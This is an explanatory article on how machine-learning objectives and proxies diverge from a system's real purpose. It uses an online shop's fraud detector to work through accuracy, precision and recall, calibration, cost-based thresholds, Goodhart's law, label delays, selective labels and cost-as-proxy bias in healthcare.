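# Machine learning objectives and the real purpose of a system: accuracy, profit and other proxies

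## From a system's purpose to a number it can optimise

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer fits a rule to recorded examples, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. An engineer picks a measurable quantity, such as the share of past cases the rule gets right, and a training procedure adjusts the rule to make that quantity as high as possible, or as low as possible if it measures error. The system's purpose, meaning what the people responsible for it want it to achieve, is seldom such a quantity, so they use a stand-in called a proxy.

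Proxies are common well outside computing. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth notes that we care about education but measure test scores, and care about health but measure step count. Neth says people accept proxies because they let us make decisions when the real value is too complicated to measure. Any problem with a system's proxy therefore comes from how far it can diverge from the system's purpose, not from the use of a proxy in itself.

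### A shop and its fraud detector

An online shop that accepts cards gets some orders from thieves using stolen card details. When the real cardholder notices and disputes the payment, the bank reverses it, usually at the shop's expense. This reversal is called a chargeback. To protect itself, the shop runs every order through a fraud detector before shipping it.

The detector has two parts. One is a classifier, which uses the facts of an order (the amount, the age of the customer's account, whether the delivery address matches the card's billing address) to estimate how likely the order is to be fraud, as a score from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results into a total *z*, and converts the total into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of −4 gives about 0.02.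 Training means finding good weights from past orders. Each past order has a label, the recorded outcome the model should learn to predict, which here is whether a chargeback followed.

The other part is a threshold. The shop declines every order that scores above it and accepts the rest. Changing the threshold takes a minute and needs no retraining.

Every order then ends in one of four ways. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 orders in a month, 170 of them fraudulent, and declines 400 orders.

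| | Fraudulent order | Legitimate order |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop declines** | Caught fraud (true positive): 120 | False decline (false positive): 280 |
| **Shop accepts** | Missed fraud (false negative): 50 | Good sale (true negative): 99,550 |

Three common measures come from these counts. Accuracy is the share of all orders that the shop handled correctly, (120 + 99,550) out of 100,000, or 99.67%. Precision is the share of declined orders that really were fraud, 120 out of 400, or 30%. Recall is the share of fraudulent orders that the shop declined, 120 out of 170, or about 71%.

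Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. If the shop raises its threshold so that it declines only 100 orders, 70 of them fraudulent, precision rises to 70% and recall drops to 41%. The better setting depends on how much each kind of mistake costs, which neither percentage measures.

### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

Now suppose the shop switches the detector off and accepts everything. It makes 170 mistakes, one for each fraud, so its accuracy is 99.83%, higher than the 99.67% it had when the detector was catching most of the fraud.

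These proportions are realistic. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial from the company behind much of the work on the scikit-learn software library, uses a public dataset of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 (0.17%) are fraudulent. A system that approved every transaction would be 99.83% accurate but would stop no fraud.

Accuracy produces this result because it gives every order the same weight and counts a missed fraud as one mistake, the same as a false decline. Legitimate orders outnumber fraudulent ones by almost 580 to 1, so accuracy mostly reflects how the system treats honest customers. A manager who chose by accuracy alone would rank the stricter threshold first, at 99.87%, though it lets 100 of the 170 frauds through. Having no detector would rank second, and the detector that caught the most fraud would rank last.

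Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither counts the 99,550 good sales that were correctly approved. Approving everything gives a recall of zero. But recall alone is just as easy to maximise without being useful, since a shop can get perfect recall by declining every order. Probabl's tutorial more directly assigns a sum of money to each of the four outcomes, and the next section works through that calculation.

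### What the scores add: calibration and loss

The table of outcomes records that the shop declined an order, but not whether the order's score was 0.51 or 0.99. Judging the scores themselves requires checking their calibration. Scores are calibrated when they match actual frequencies, so that about 20% of the orders scored 0.2 turn out to be fraud. A shop needs calibrated scores to estimate how much money it could gain or lose on an order, because an uncalibrated score only shows how the order ranks against others.

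Calibration isn't sufficient, though. A model that gave every order a score of 0.0017 would be perfectly calibrated for this shop but wouldn't help separate thieves from customers.

Training uses a loss function, a formula for error that it makes as small as it can, rather than the table or a calibration chart. A standard choice for classifiers is log loss. An order with score *p* has a loss of −ln *p* if it turns out to be fraud and −ln(1 − *p*) if it turns out to be legitimate. Confident errors therefore add the most to the total: a fraud scored at 0.9 adds about 0.1, one scored at 0.1 adds 2.3, and one scored at 0.01 adds 4.6.

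Log loss is lowest, on average, when the model's scores are the true probabilities, which makes it what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. To see why, suppose that orders of a certain type are fraudulent with true probability *q*, and the model scores them all *p*. The average loss is then −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only where *p* = *q*. Probabl tunes its model on log loss because of this property, and checks calibration afterwards.

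If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 means declining an order when fraud is more likely than not. That rule makes the fewest mistakes, so it gives the highest accuracy. It is also the default in scikit-learn, but Probabl comments that there is no reason to believe it is the best choice for the business.

### The chain of substitutions

Several steps separate what the shop's owner wants from what the computer calculates. In most of these steps, somebody has replaced one thing with another that is easier to record or compute.

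| Link | In the shop | What can slip |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Honest customers get their goods, thieves don't, and the shop stays in business | The owner may never have settled how much of one to give up for another. |
| Business goal | This quarter's profit on card orders | A refused customer who never comes back costs the shop money in later quarters. |
| Label | "A chargeback followed" | Some cardholders dispute purchases they did make, and some victims never notice the theft. |
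| Loss function | Log loss over past orders | A €5 fraud and a €5,000 fraud with the same score add the same loss. |
| Threshold | Decline above 0.5 | The default suits only a shop for which both mistakes cost the same. |
| Offline metric (quality on stored data, before launch) | Precision and recall on last year's orders | Nobody learns the true outcome of an order that the shop refused, and thieves have changed their methods since. |
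| Live result | Profit during a four-week trial | Chargebacks can arrive after the trial ends, and customers may drift away later still. |

The live trial measures how well the shop meets its business goal, but only for the weeks the trial runs. The shop uses every measure between the goal and the trial to predict the trial's result.

A distinction of Neth's helps sort these slips by kind. A proxy may depend on only some of the things that matter, as log loss does when it leaves out the size of the order. It may include the right things but weigh them too simply, as accuracy does when it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Or it may measure something different that happens to go along with what we care about, as chargebacks go along with fraud. An engineer can add a missing amount to the formula, and someone who knows the business can estimate what each kind of mistake costs, but changing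 the formula won't fix a label that recorded the wrong event.

The usual tests won't reveal this problem either. A test on stored orders compares the model's decisions with the labels, so if the labels count some honest customers as thieves, the test marks a model correct for repeating the error.

### Where the idea comes from

Several writers in different fields made this general point in the 1970s. Their claims differed somewhat, but people have conflated them ever since.

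The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his cases, schools in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests might well be good indicators of achievement under normal teaching, but that they lost that value once the scores became the goal.

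In "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr made the simpler point that organisations often reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for publishing. Kerr also discussed doctors, who can err by sending a sick patient home or by treating a healthy one. Society hopes they will avoid both errors but punishes mainly the first, so doctors lean towards treatment. The shop's table of outcomes has the same two kinds of error. If the shop paid its fraud team for keeping chargebacks low while hoping for profit, it would get many false declines. No statistical relationship has to break down for this to happen, because the team is doing what it is paid to do.

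Goodhart's law began with a relationship that broke down. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Charles Goodhart recalls that, as an economist at the Bank of England, he helped to estimate an equation linking the amount of money people hold to incomes and interest rates. The equation looked quite stable in 1970, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending, reasoning that interest rates alone could keep the money supply in check. After the controls were lifted, lending and the broad measure of money rose sharply in 1972 and 1973, far beyond what the equation implied. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributed much of the rise to the change of regime itself, since banks could now compete for deposits by offering much better rates. He also noticed that such equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always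 in the equation for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart put that observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, which he later reprinted in a book as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In the memoir, Goodhart recalls it more loosely, as a claim about governments in particular and without the words "tend to".

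The wording most people now know as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which discusses the audit of British universities, she observed that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" as soon as people make a target of it. According to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open research, Strathern was talking about examination performance. McIntyre (2000) adds that the restatement followed a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin on accountability. Even recent scholarship can obscure the origin. Neth, for example, gives the law in Strathern's form but cites Goodhart and Kerr for it. Manheim and Garrabrant think Campbell arguably has a better claim to having come first.

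The two wordings make different claims. Goodhart's is about a link between two quantities. Britain's money statistics still counted money correctly in 1973, but the inference from money to incomes failed. Strathern's slogan is about measures in general and has no "tend to" in it. Taken literally, it is too strong, because many targets remain informative under mild pressure. The mathematical models and experiments covered later address how much pressure a proxy can be put under before it stops being informative.

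The 1975 wording fits a fraud detector more closely. Suppose that honest customers' delivery addresses usually match their billing addresses, and that thieves' addresses usually don't. That is an observed statistical regularity, and a classifier will pick it up. When the shop starts to accept or refuse orders based on it, thieves have a reason to make the addresses match, and the regularity weakens. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), which Goodhart wrote with Christopher Hennessy, quotes the law in its original form and applies it to the algorithms that lenders use to score credit applicants.

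## Why accepting more fraud can raise profit

When a shop refuses an honest customer's order, it loses the profit it would have made on the sale. Neither accuracy nor the amount of fraud stopped includes that loss. Once the owner estimates how much money the shop loses on each honest order it refuses and each fraudulent order it accepts, a short calculation gives the best threshold for refusing orders. If the shop has been refusing orders too readily, this threshold will be higher than the current one, and adopting it will let in more fraud but increase profit.

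### The break-even probability

Suppose a shop earns *g* on each legitimate order it accepts and loses *l* on each fraudulent one. If it declines an order, it neither earns nor loses anything. Accepting an order that has probability *p* of being fraud then brings in, on average,

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*.

This is above zero when *p*(*g* + *l*) is less than *g*, so the shop should accept the order when

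*p* < *g*/(*g* + *l*).

A shop that earns $30 on a good order and loses $90 on a fraudulent one should accept any order whose probability of fraud is below 30/(30 + 90), or 25%. At 25%, the shop breaks even, because the profit on three good orders equals the loss on one fraud.

The threshold that maximises accuracy, one half, is the special case in which *g* and *l* are equal.

Suppose the shop charges $100 for goods that cost it $70, and a fraud costs it only the goods. Then *g* is $30 and *l* is $70. They add up to the price, so the break-even probability equals the profit margin, 30%. A seller with a 5% margin should therefore refuse an order that has a 6% chance of being fraud, while a seller with a 90% margin should accept one that is more likely than not to be fraud. Other costs of fraud lower the break-even probability. If the bank also charges the shop a $20 fee for each chargeback,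 the loss rises to $90 and the break-even probability falls to 25%.

### Four bands of orders

Suppose this shop receives 10,000 orders of $100 each. Its fraud detector produces calibrated scores and sorts the orders into four bands. A software company receives an identical set of orders. Its product costs almost nothing to copy, so it earns $90 on a good order and loses $30 on a fraudulent one.

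| Chance of fraud | Orders | Legitimate | Fraudulent | Shop's gain from accepting the band | Software company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9,000 | 8,982 | 18 | $267,840 | $807,840 |
| 5% | 700 | 665 | 35 | $16,800 | $58,800 |
| 40% | 200 | 120 | 80 | −$3,600 | $8,400 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 60 | −$4,200 | $1,800 |

Adding up the bands gives the result of each possible threshold.

| Orders accepted | Frauds stopped, out of 193 | Accuracy | Shop's profit | Software company's profit |
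|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% band only | 175 | 91.57% | $267,840 | $807,840 |
| Up to the 5% band | 140 | 97.87% | $284,640 | $866,640 |
| Up to the 40% band | 60 | 98.27% | $281,040 | $875,040 |
| Everything | 0 | 98.07% | $276,840 | $876,840 |

Each column has its best value in a different row. A fraud team judged on how much fraud it stops would accept only the 0.2% band. The shop earns most by also accepting the 5% band, and accuracy is highest when it accepts the 40% band too. The software company does best with no detector.

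If the shop relaxes its strictest policy to accept the 5% band, the number of frauds it lets through almost triples, from 18 to 53, and its fraud losses rise from $1,620 to $4,770. Its profit still rises by $16,800, because the band contains 19 honest customers for every thief. The shop would earn $9,000 more by switching the detector off than by using the strictest policy, which saves $15,750 in fraud losses but turns away 825 honest customers who would have brought in $24,750.

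Accepting more fraud doesn't always raise profit, though. A shop that set its threshold by accuracy would accept the 40% band, and it would gain $3,600 by refusing it. Whether a shop should accept more fraud or less depends on whether its threshold is below or above the break-even point.

The shop doesn't need to know its costs precisely. If it gains $30 per good order, accepting the 5% band and refusing the 40% band is the best policy as long as each fraud loses it between $45 and $570. Precise costs matter only when many orders score close to the limit.

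### Order size, reviews and annoyed customers

Real orders differ in value, and many shops can send a doubtful order to a human investigator instead of refusing it outright. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in use at Amazon that chooses between passing an order and investigating it. Their rule uses the order's value *v*, the profit margin *m*, the share *d* of the value that the company loses on a missed fraud (usually 1 − *m*), the cost *c* of an investigation, and a cost of friction *f*. Friction here means the harm done by investigating an honest customer, such as lost future business or the price of an apology coupon. The payoffs are:

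| | Honest customer | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | *vm* | −*vd* |
| **Investigate** | −*c* − *f* | −*c* |

Passing an order earns *vm*(1 − *p*) − *vdp* on average, and investigating it earns −*c* − *f*(1 − *p*). Passing is better when

*p* < (*vm* + *c* + *f*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*).

Butler and colleagues' printed formula for the expected profit from investigating an order subtracts the review cost twice when the order is fraudulent. Their payoff table and final rule subtract it only once, as this section does.

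With a 10% margin, a $5 review and $10 of friction, a $500 order should pass if its chance of fraud is below 65/510, about 12.7%. For a $50 order the limit is 20/60, about 33%, because the $15 in review and friction costs for an honest customer is large compared with the value of the goods at risk. Orders below about $5.56 should always pass, since the review would cost more than the goods. For very large orders the fixed costs hardly matter, and the limit approaches the 10% profit margin.

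Butler and colleagues reject the simpler method of multiplying an order's value by its chance of fraud and investigating when the result exceeds a cut-off, because it would send almost every expensive order to an investigator. With a cut-off of $20, a $2,000 order would go to review at a 1% chance of fraud. Their rule lets it through until the chance reaches about 10.7%, because the profit from an honest buyer also grows with the price.

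The rule depends heavily on the payoff table's assumption that an investigated order from an honest customer earns no margin, as if the sale always fell through. If the investigator cleared every honest customer and the sale went ahead, the rule would become *p* < (*c* + *f*)/(*vd* + *f*). The limit would drop from 12.7% to about 3.3% for the $500 order, and from 33% to about 27% for the $50 order. A company that usually keeps the sale after a review should therefore investigate many more of its expensive orders than the published rule implies.

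*Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* (2020), the company's account of its own system, gives a formula for a reviewed order. The formula includes the margin if the reviewer approves an honest customer's order and the cost of the goods if the reviewer approves a fraud by mistake. Each review cost between $3 and $20 and made the customer wait two to six hours.

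### Fraud as a business expense

People who work in payments make the same case without the algebra. In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, the finance and technology writer Patrick McKenzie imagines a new director of fraud proposing a target to the chief executive. He argues that aiming for zero fraud would be as silly as a marketing director aiming to spend nothing on marketing, and that both should consider what the next dollar brings in.

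A shop could eliminate fraud by trusting nobody. McKenzie gives the example of a shop that insists on a firm handshake before every sale, which would keep out international fraud gangs but also every customer who lives too far away to visit. Online shops face milder versions of this tradeoff. Asking for a billing address helps verify the card, but extra fields on a checkout form nearly always reduce the share of visitors who finish buying. Letting people buy without an account increases sales, but it also increases fraud because the shop has no history to judge them by.

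The shop gets to make this choice because it usually pays for the chargebacks, and McKenzie says most businesses absorb that loss as they do rent or salaries. (The cardholder's own trouble in disputing the payment doesn't enter the shop's sums.)

McKenzie also observes that sellers with high margins tolerate more fraud, as the break-even rule predicts. Companies that sell games, streaming or software often have margins above 90% and accept a lot of fraud to make buying easy. Sellers of phones and game consoles have thin margins and goods that thieves can easily resell, so they check far more orders, and some hold every first-time order until they have spoken to the buyer.

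The claim in McKenzie's title is hard to dispute, partly because it is modest. Almost every order carries some risk, so any shop that is right to stay open has an optimal amount of fraud above zero. Even the strictest policy in the four-band example lets 18 frauds through. But this doesn't show that a particular shop should accept more fraud than it does now. That would require evidence that the shop is refusing orders whose fraud risk is below its break-even point, and McKenzie offers reasoning and industry experience but no profit figures.

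Roberta Del Monte Radford, who works on payment risk at Airbnb, told a conference that businesses often underestimate the cost of making every customer prove their identity, according to Stripe's *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026*. This comes closer to a claim that companies refuse or obstruct customers too much. It too is testimony, reported by a company that sells fraud-prevention tools.

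### How one missed fraud affects other orders

The break-even rule treats each order separately, which is its main weakness as a guide to total profit. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard penalise businesses whose overall fraud rate gets too high, so a fraudulent order that takes a business over the limit can cost it far more than the goods and the fee.

The bank that issued a card has to authorise the payment before a sale goes through. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* describes banks authorising fewer of Microsoft's payments, including legitimate ones, when a larger share turned out to be fraudulent. The correlation between the fraud rate and the bank acceptance rate was about −0.98. Microsoft estimates that each extra percentage point of fraud lowered bank acceptance by about 15 percentage points.

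In the four-band example, accepting the 5% band raises the share of fraud among the orders the shop sends to the banks from 0.2% to about 0.55%. At Microsoft's ratio, the banks would then refuse roughly another 5% of the shop's orders. If those refusals fell evenly on honest customers and thieves, they would cost the shop nearly $15,000, leaving only about $2,000 of its $16,800 gain.

There is little reason to expect the same ratio at a small shop. Microsoft's figure comes from a correlation between two rates at one company, so something else may have changed both. Still, if banks react at all, a shop that ignores their reaction will set its threshold too high. It could account for the reaction by adding the expected loss of other sales to *l*.

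### What companies have measured

The break-even rule is arithmetic and holds whenever its assumptions do, but the evidence that real companies refuse too many orders is weaker. Published accounts from a French retailer, Deliveroo and Microsoft all describe gains from weighing both kinds of mistake, but none documents a company that accepted more fraud and measured a higher profit as a result.

The French case went in the opposite direction. In *Tree-based Cost Sensitive Methods for Fraud Detection in Imbalanced Data*, Metzler, Badiche and colleagues worked with Blitz, a company that advises retailers on which payments to accept. They trained several models on six months of one retailer's transactions, about 1.66 million, and tested them on about a million from the next four months. Their main result was a 1.43% increase in the retailer's profit from models that take money into account.

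That number is the difference between how far two models fell short of the profit a perfect model would have made on the test data. A standard model fell short by 2.99%, and the researchers' best model, trained on a loss function that includes money, fell short by 1.56%. The difference of 1.43 percentage points was worth about €60,000.

The more profitable model let in less fraud. Its recall was 13.3%, against 5.66% for the standard model, but its precision was only 18.8%, against 68.1%. Those percentages imply that it refused over eight times as many payments and more than 20 times as many honest customers. Much of the effect came from moving the threshold. A separate ordinary model, trained without costs, had a shortfall of 3.01% when its threshold was set to match the standard model's precision, and 2.26% when it was set to maximise profit. That change in threshold raised recall from 6.49%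 to 16.6%.

So this retailer had been more lenient than its break-even point justified. Metzler and colleagues explain that the retailer lost little by refusing a genuine payment but nearly the whole amount by accepting a fraudulent one. Their poster on the same work helps to explain why refusals cost so little. Blitz specialises in cheque fraud, and the formula for the cost of a false decline includes the chance that a customer whose cheque the shop refuses will complete the purchase anyway.

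The €60,000 is also a calculated figure, since nobody tested the model in a shop. It depends on the researchers' assumptions about refused customers, including a fixed charge of 5 for annoying each one. They noted that some retailers would rather not refuse good customers even when doing so raises profit under the formula. Raising the charge to 20 during training roughly doubled the precision but increased the shortfall, still measured with the original charge, to 1.94%.

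Deliveroo's *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* (2023) comes closer to a live test of the claim. 3DS is a check in which the cardholder confirms a payment, for example with a one-time passcode. It stops most card fraud, but some genuine customers abandon the purchase when they have to complete it. Deliveroo had built up many hand-written rules for deciding which orders to check. In late 2022 it ran A/B tests on the rules that affected the most orders, turning a given rule off for some users and keeping it on for the others.

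To judge each rule, Deliveroo added up the extra operating profit and the saved 3DS fees when the rule was off, then subtracted the extra chargeback and compensation costs. By this measure, many rules cost the business more than they saved. After changing them, Deliveroo cut the share of orders it checked by nearly 40%.

This is good evidence that a company can lose money by being too suspicious, because it comes from randomised comparisons with real customers and the calculation subtracts fraud losses. It is weaker evidence for accepting more fraud, because Deliveroo says the change brought no additional fraud risk. If so, the rules were mostly affecting honest customers. Deliveroo doesn't publish the profit gained or the fraud rates in the two groups. Removing a check also differs from raising a threshold, which makes a shop accept orders it would otherwise have refused.

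Microsoft reports that its new system cut fraud losses by 0.52% between 2016 and 2018, a reduction it values at $75 million. It also reports that wrongful rejections fell by 1.38 percentage points and bank acceptance rose by 7.7 points. Better scores made this possible, because a detector that separates thieves from customers more accurately lets the company reject fewer honest orders, both cheap and expensive, and still stop more fraud. These figures compare two periods without a control group, and Microsoft launched the system as a product for other merchants in 2019.

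Amazon's published results for FraudFox don't settle the question either. Butler and colleagues show that losses from missed fraud fell after the system went live, but they give no figures for profit or for customers lost to friction.

### What a refused customer costs

All these calculations need a figure for the harm done by a false decline, which shops find harder to estimate than the cost of a chargeback. In the break-even rule, *g* should be everything the shop gives up by refusing an honest customer, which may be less than the profit on the order. If two thirds of refused customers paid another way, a false decline would cost the $100 shop $10 on average instead of $30, and its limit would fall from 25% to 10%.

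A false decline may also cost more. If a third of refused customers never come back, and each would have brought in another $90 of profit over the years, the average cost of a false decline is $60. The limit then rises to 40%, so accepting orders in the 40% band would be just as profitable as refusing them, as the shop had been doing. If only one refused customer in 20 leaves for good, the limit is about 28%.

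The available figures are too unreliable to show which of these cases is typical. ClearSale's *New research shows 33% of US consumers drop retailers after a false decline* cites a March 2020 survey of more than a thousand American online shoppers, a third of whom said they would never return to a shop that wrongly refused them. Elsewhere ClearSale puts the share at 41%. Both figures are based on what people say they would do, which may be very different from what they do when the shop has what they want. ClearSale also sells fraud screening, so it benefits if merchants worry about false declines.

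Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) reports that customers are 2.5 times less likely to use a card again after it has been declined more than three times. This figure concerns behaviour, but it covers every kind of decline, including those for lack of funds. It also reflects loyalty to the card rather than to the shop, where a customer might still buy with another card. People whose cards are declined repeatedly may also differ from other customers in ways that would have made them stop using the card anyway.

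Estimates of how often false declines happen vary just as much. The research firm Javelin once estimated that 15% of American cardholders had at least one legitimate payment refused in a year, worth almost $118 billion in total. Javelin's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* puts the share at 6.7% of consumers for 2017. PYMNTS's *The Truth About False Positives’ 3X Factor* reports that a Javelin white paper commissioned by Riskified, another seller of fraud prevention, found false declines to be three times as common as card fraud. Chargebacks911, which sells help with payment disputes, says in FF News' *False Declines Are Quietly Costing Merchants More Than Fraud Itself, Warns Chargebacks911* that fraud filters can block 75 times as much legitimate revenue as fraud. By comparison, the French model that refused so many honest customers turned away about four of them for every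 fraudster.

A shop can do better by measuring its own false declines. ClearSale's *The State of False Declines in E-Commerce* describes merchants who approve some suspicious orders as a control group and see which end in chargebacks. Others look for refused customers who try again and succeed without a later dispute. Approving suspicious orders costs money because some are fraudulent, but a shop that refuses them all never finds out how many were legitimate.

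## What the training label records and what it misses

The calculations so far assumed that the shop knows which of its past orders were fraudulent. But it has only a list of chargebacks, and a model trained on that list predicts chargebacks. The system's objective can therefore differ from its purpose before training begins.

### How an order gets its label

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card to buy a $100 jacket on 3 March, and the shop ships it the next day. The cardholder notices the charge on a statement at the end of the month and disputes it in April. Until the chargeback arrives, the order looks like a legitimate sale.

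If the shop retrains its model in late March, this order goes into the training data as legitimate, along with many other recent frauds. Suppose cardholders have so far disputed only half the frauds in the data. The model's scores will then be about half as high as they should be. In the four-band example, orders with a 40% chance of fraud would score 20%, below the shop's 25% limit, so the shop would accept the whole band and lose $3,600. Checking calibration on the same data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the check would use the same wrong labels.

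The shop could wait three months for the disputes to arrive, but its model's training data would then leave out the last three months of fraud. *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues, 2021) warns that fraudsters change their methods constantly and that a model's performance drops quickly without retraining.

Some customers dispute purchases they did make, which people in payments call friendly fraud. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues, 2020) defines the term to cover both customers who lie to get their money back and customers with a real complaint, such as a hotel guest unhappy with the condition of the room.

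Other frauds never lead to a dispute, for example because the cardholder doesn't read the statement. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues therefore trust "not fraudulent" labels less than "fraudulent" ones. When a model flags an order recorded as legitimate, the record may be wrong. If the labels come from chargebacks, friendly fraud makes the "fraudulent" ones doubtful too.

A short formula shows what the model learns. Let *q* be the chance that a thief placed an order, *d* the chance that a fraud leads to a chargeback before the shop collects its data, and *h* the chance that an honest purchase does. The model learns to estimate

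*qd* + (1 − *q*)*h*.

If *q* is 2%, *d* is 70% and *h* is 1%, the result is 2.38%. This is close to the true 2% only by luck, since over 40% of those chargebacks are for purchases the real cardholders made. The model will therefore learn to detect signs of dissatisfied customers as well as thieves.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the shop wants the score for. The shop loses money on a chargeback no matter who files it, and loses nothing on a fraud that nobody disputes. So if the goal is this quarter's profit, chargebacks are close to the right thing to predict, apart from the delay. They are a worse label if the goal is to keep thieves out and treat honest customers well. The remedies also differ. A shop can stop theft by refusing orders, but a hotel whose guests dispute their bills may need to improve its rooms.

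### Orders that never get a label

A declined order gets no label, because the shop takes no payment to dispute. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives loans, admissions and bail as other examples. A court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases the defendant.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that some missing outcomes exist but are hidden, while others never come to exist. A declined order involves both. Whether a thief placed the order is a hidden fact, and the chargeback that would have served as its label never happens.

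Suppose the shop's 10,000 monthly orders fall into four groups, and every fraudulent order it accepts leads to a prompt chargeback. Some customers use a forwarding address, a warehouse that sends parcels on to another country.

| Group | Orders | Fraudulent | Current model | Fraud rate in the shop's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established customer, ordinary address | 6,000 | 6 | Accepts | 0.1% |
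| New customer, ordinary address | 3,000 | 12 | Accepts | 0.4% |
| Established customer, forwarding address | 200 | 2 | Accepts | 1% |
| New customer, forwarding address | 800 | 320 | Declines | Unknown |

The shop now trains a new logistic regression on the orders it accepted. In those records, being a new customer multiplies the odds of fraud by about 4, and using a forwarding address multiplies them by about 10. Adding weights in a logistic regression multiplies the odds, so the model multiplies the lowest-risk group's odds by 40 and gives new customers with forwarding addresses a score of about 4%. The true fraud rate for these orders is 40%, because thieves favour that combination. The shop accepts all 800 orders expecting about 31 frauds, but 320 are fraudulent and it loses $14,400.

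A test on stored orders couldn't have caught this, because none of those with known outcomes are from that group. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising the point that testing a rule against known outcomes gives a biased result when outcomes are visible only for the cases the rule accepts.

The shop will discover this mistake when the chargebacks arrive, but it may never discover that it is declining orders it should accept. Suppose it goes back to declining the group, and the thieves then move elsewhere, so that only 5% of these orders are fraudulent. Accepting them would now earn $19,200 a month, but the shop has no record of the change because it still declines them all.

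### Accepting some orders at random

The most direct remedy is to accept a random sample of the orders that the model would decline, as some of the merchants ClearSale describes already do. If the shop accepts 5% of the 800 orders, it gets 40 new labels a month. In training, the shop should count each of these orders 20 times so that they represent all 800.

The sample of 40 orders costs the shop about $720 a month while 40% of the group is fraudulent. Once the rate falls to 5%, a sample of the same size earns about $960 a month, and the shop learns from it that it is losing far more by declining the rest of the group.

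Forty orders is a small sample, though. If 16 of them are fraudulent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25%, the shop's break-even point, to 55%. Sampling also costs more when the goods are expensive, and a shop that saves money by sampling only cheap orders learns little about the expensive ones. A thief who notices that one attempt in 20 succeeds may keep trying, so the shop should make the random choice once per customer or card instead of once per order. The new labels still come from chargebacks, with the same delays and disputes. In bail decisions, the same remedy would be hard to defend because it would mean releasing a random sample of the defendants whom judges consider most dangerous.

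Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied the reverse of the shop's problem. An insurer learns whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it, so it has labels only for the claims it suspected. Insurers typically investigate the claims with the highest scores. Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to the score, so that a claim scored 0.4 is 40 times as likely to be investigated as one scored 0.01.

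In their simulations, the usual practice could fail to learn the true relationship between a claim's features and fraud, while the random choice appeared to learn it. They also proved that the insurer can keep updating its model with the standard formulas, as long as it chooses claims using only past data. The difficulty is that the claims it investigates lack variety. The evidence for the remedy comes only from simulations, and they conjecture, but do not prove, the conditions under which it works in general. A shop could adapt the idea by sampling orders most heavily just above its limit, where accepting one costs little on average.

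Other methods avoid random acceptance, but each has a limitation. Lakkaraju and colleagues used disagreement between decision-makers. If a shop has strict and lenient reviewers who see similar orders, the lenient reviewers' results show what would have happened to some of the orders that the strict ones refused. The method gives no information about orders that every reviewer refuses. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* considers using a model to fill in the missing labels, but in the shop's example such a model could have filled in 4% when the true figure was 40%.

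### Predicting cost in place of need

A label can be prompt, accurate and available for everyone and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-documented example, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year.

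The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, as well as the patients' medical records, which outsiders rarely get. Their data covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm didn't use race as an input. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

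The algorithm predicted this label well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney results at the same scores. These test results matter because a count of diagnoses is itself a proxy, and people who see doctors less often may have fewer conditions on record.

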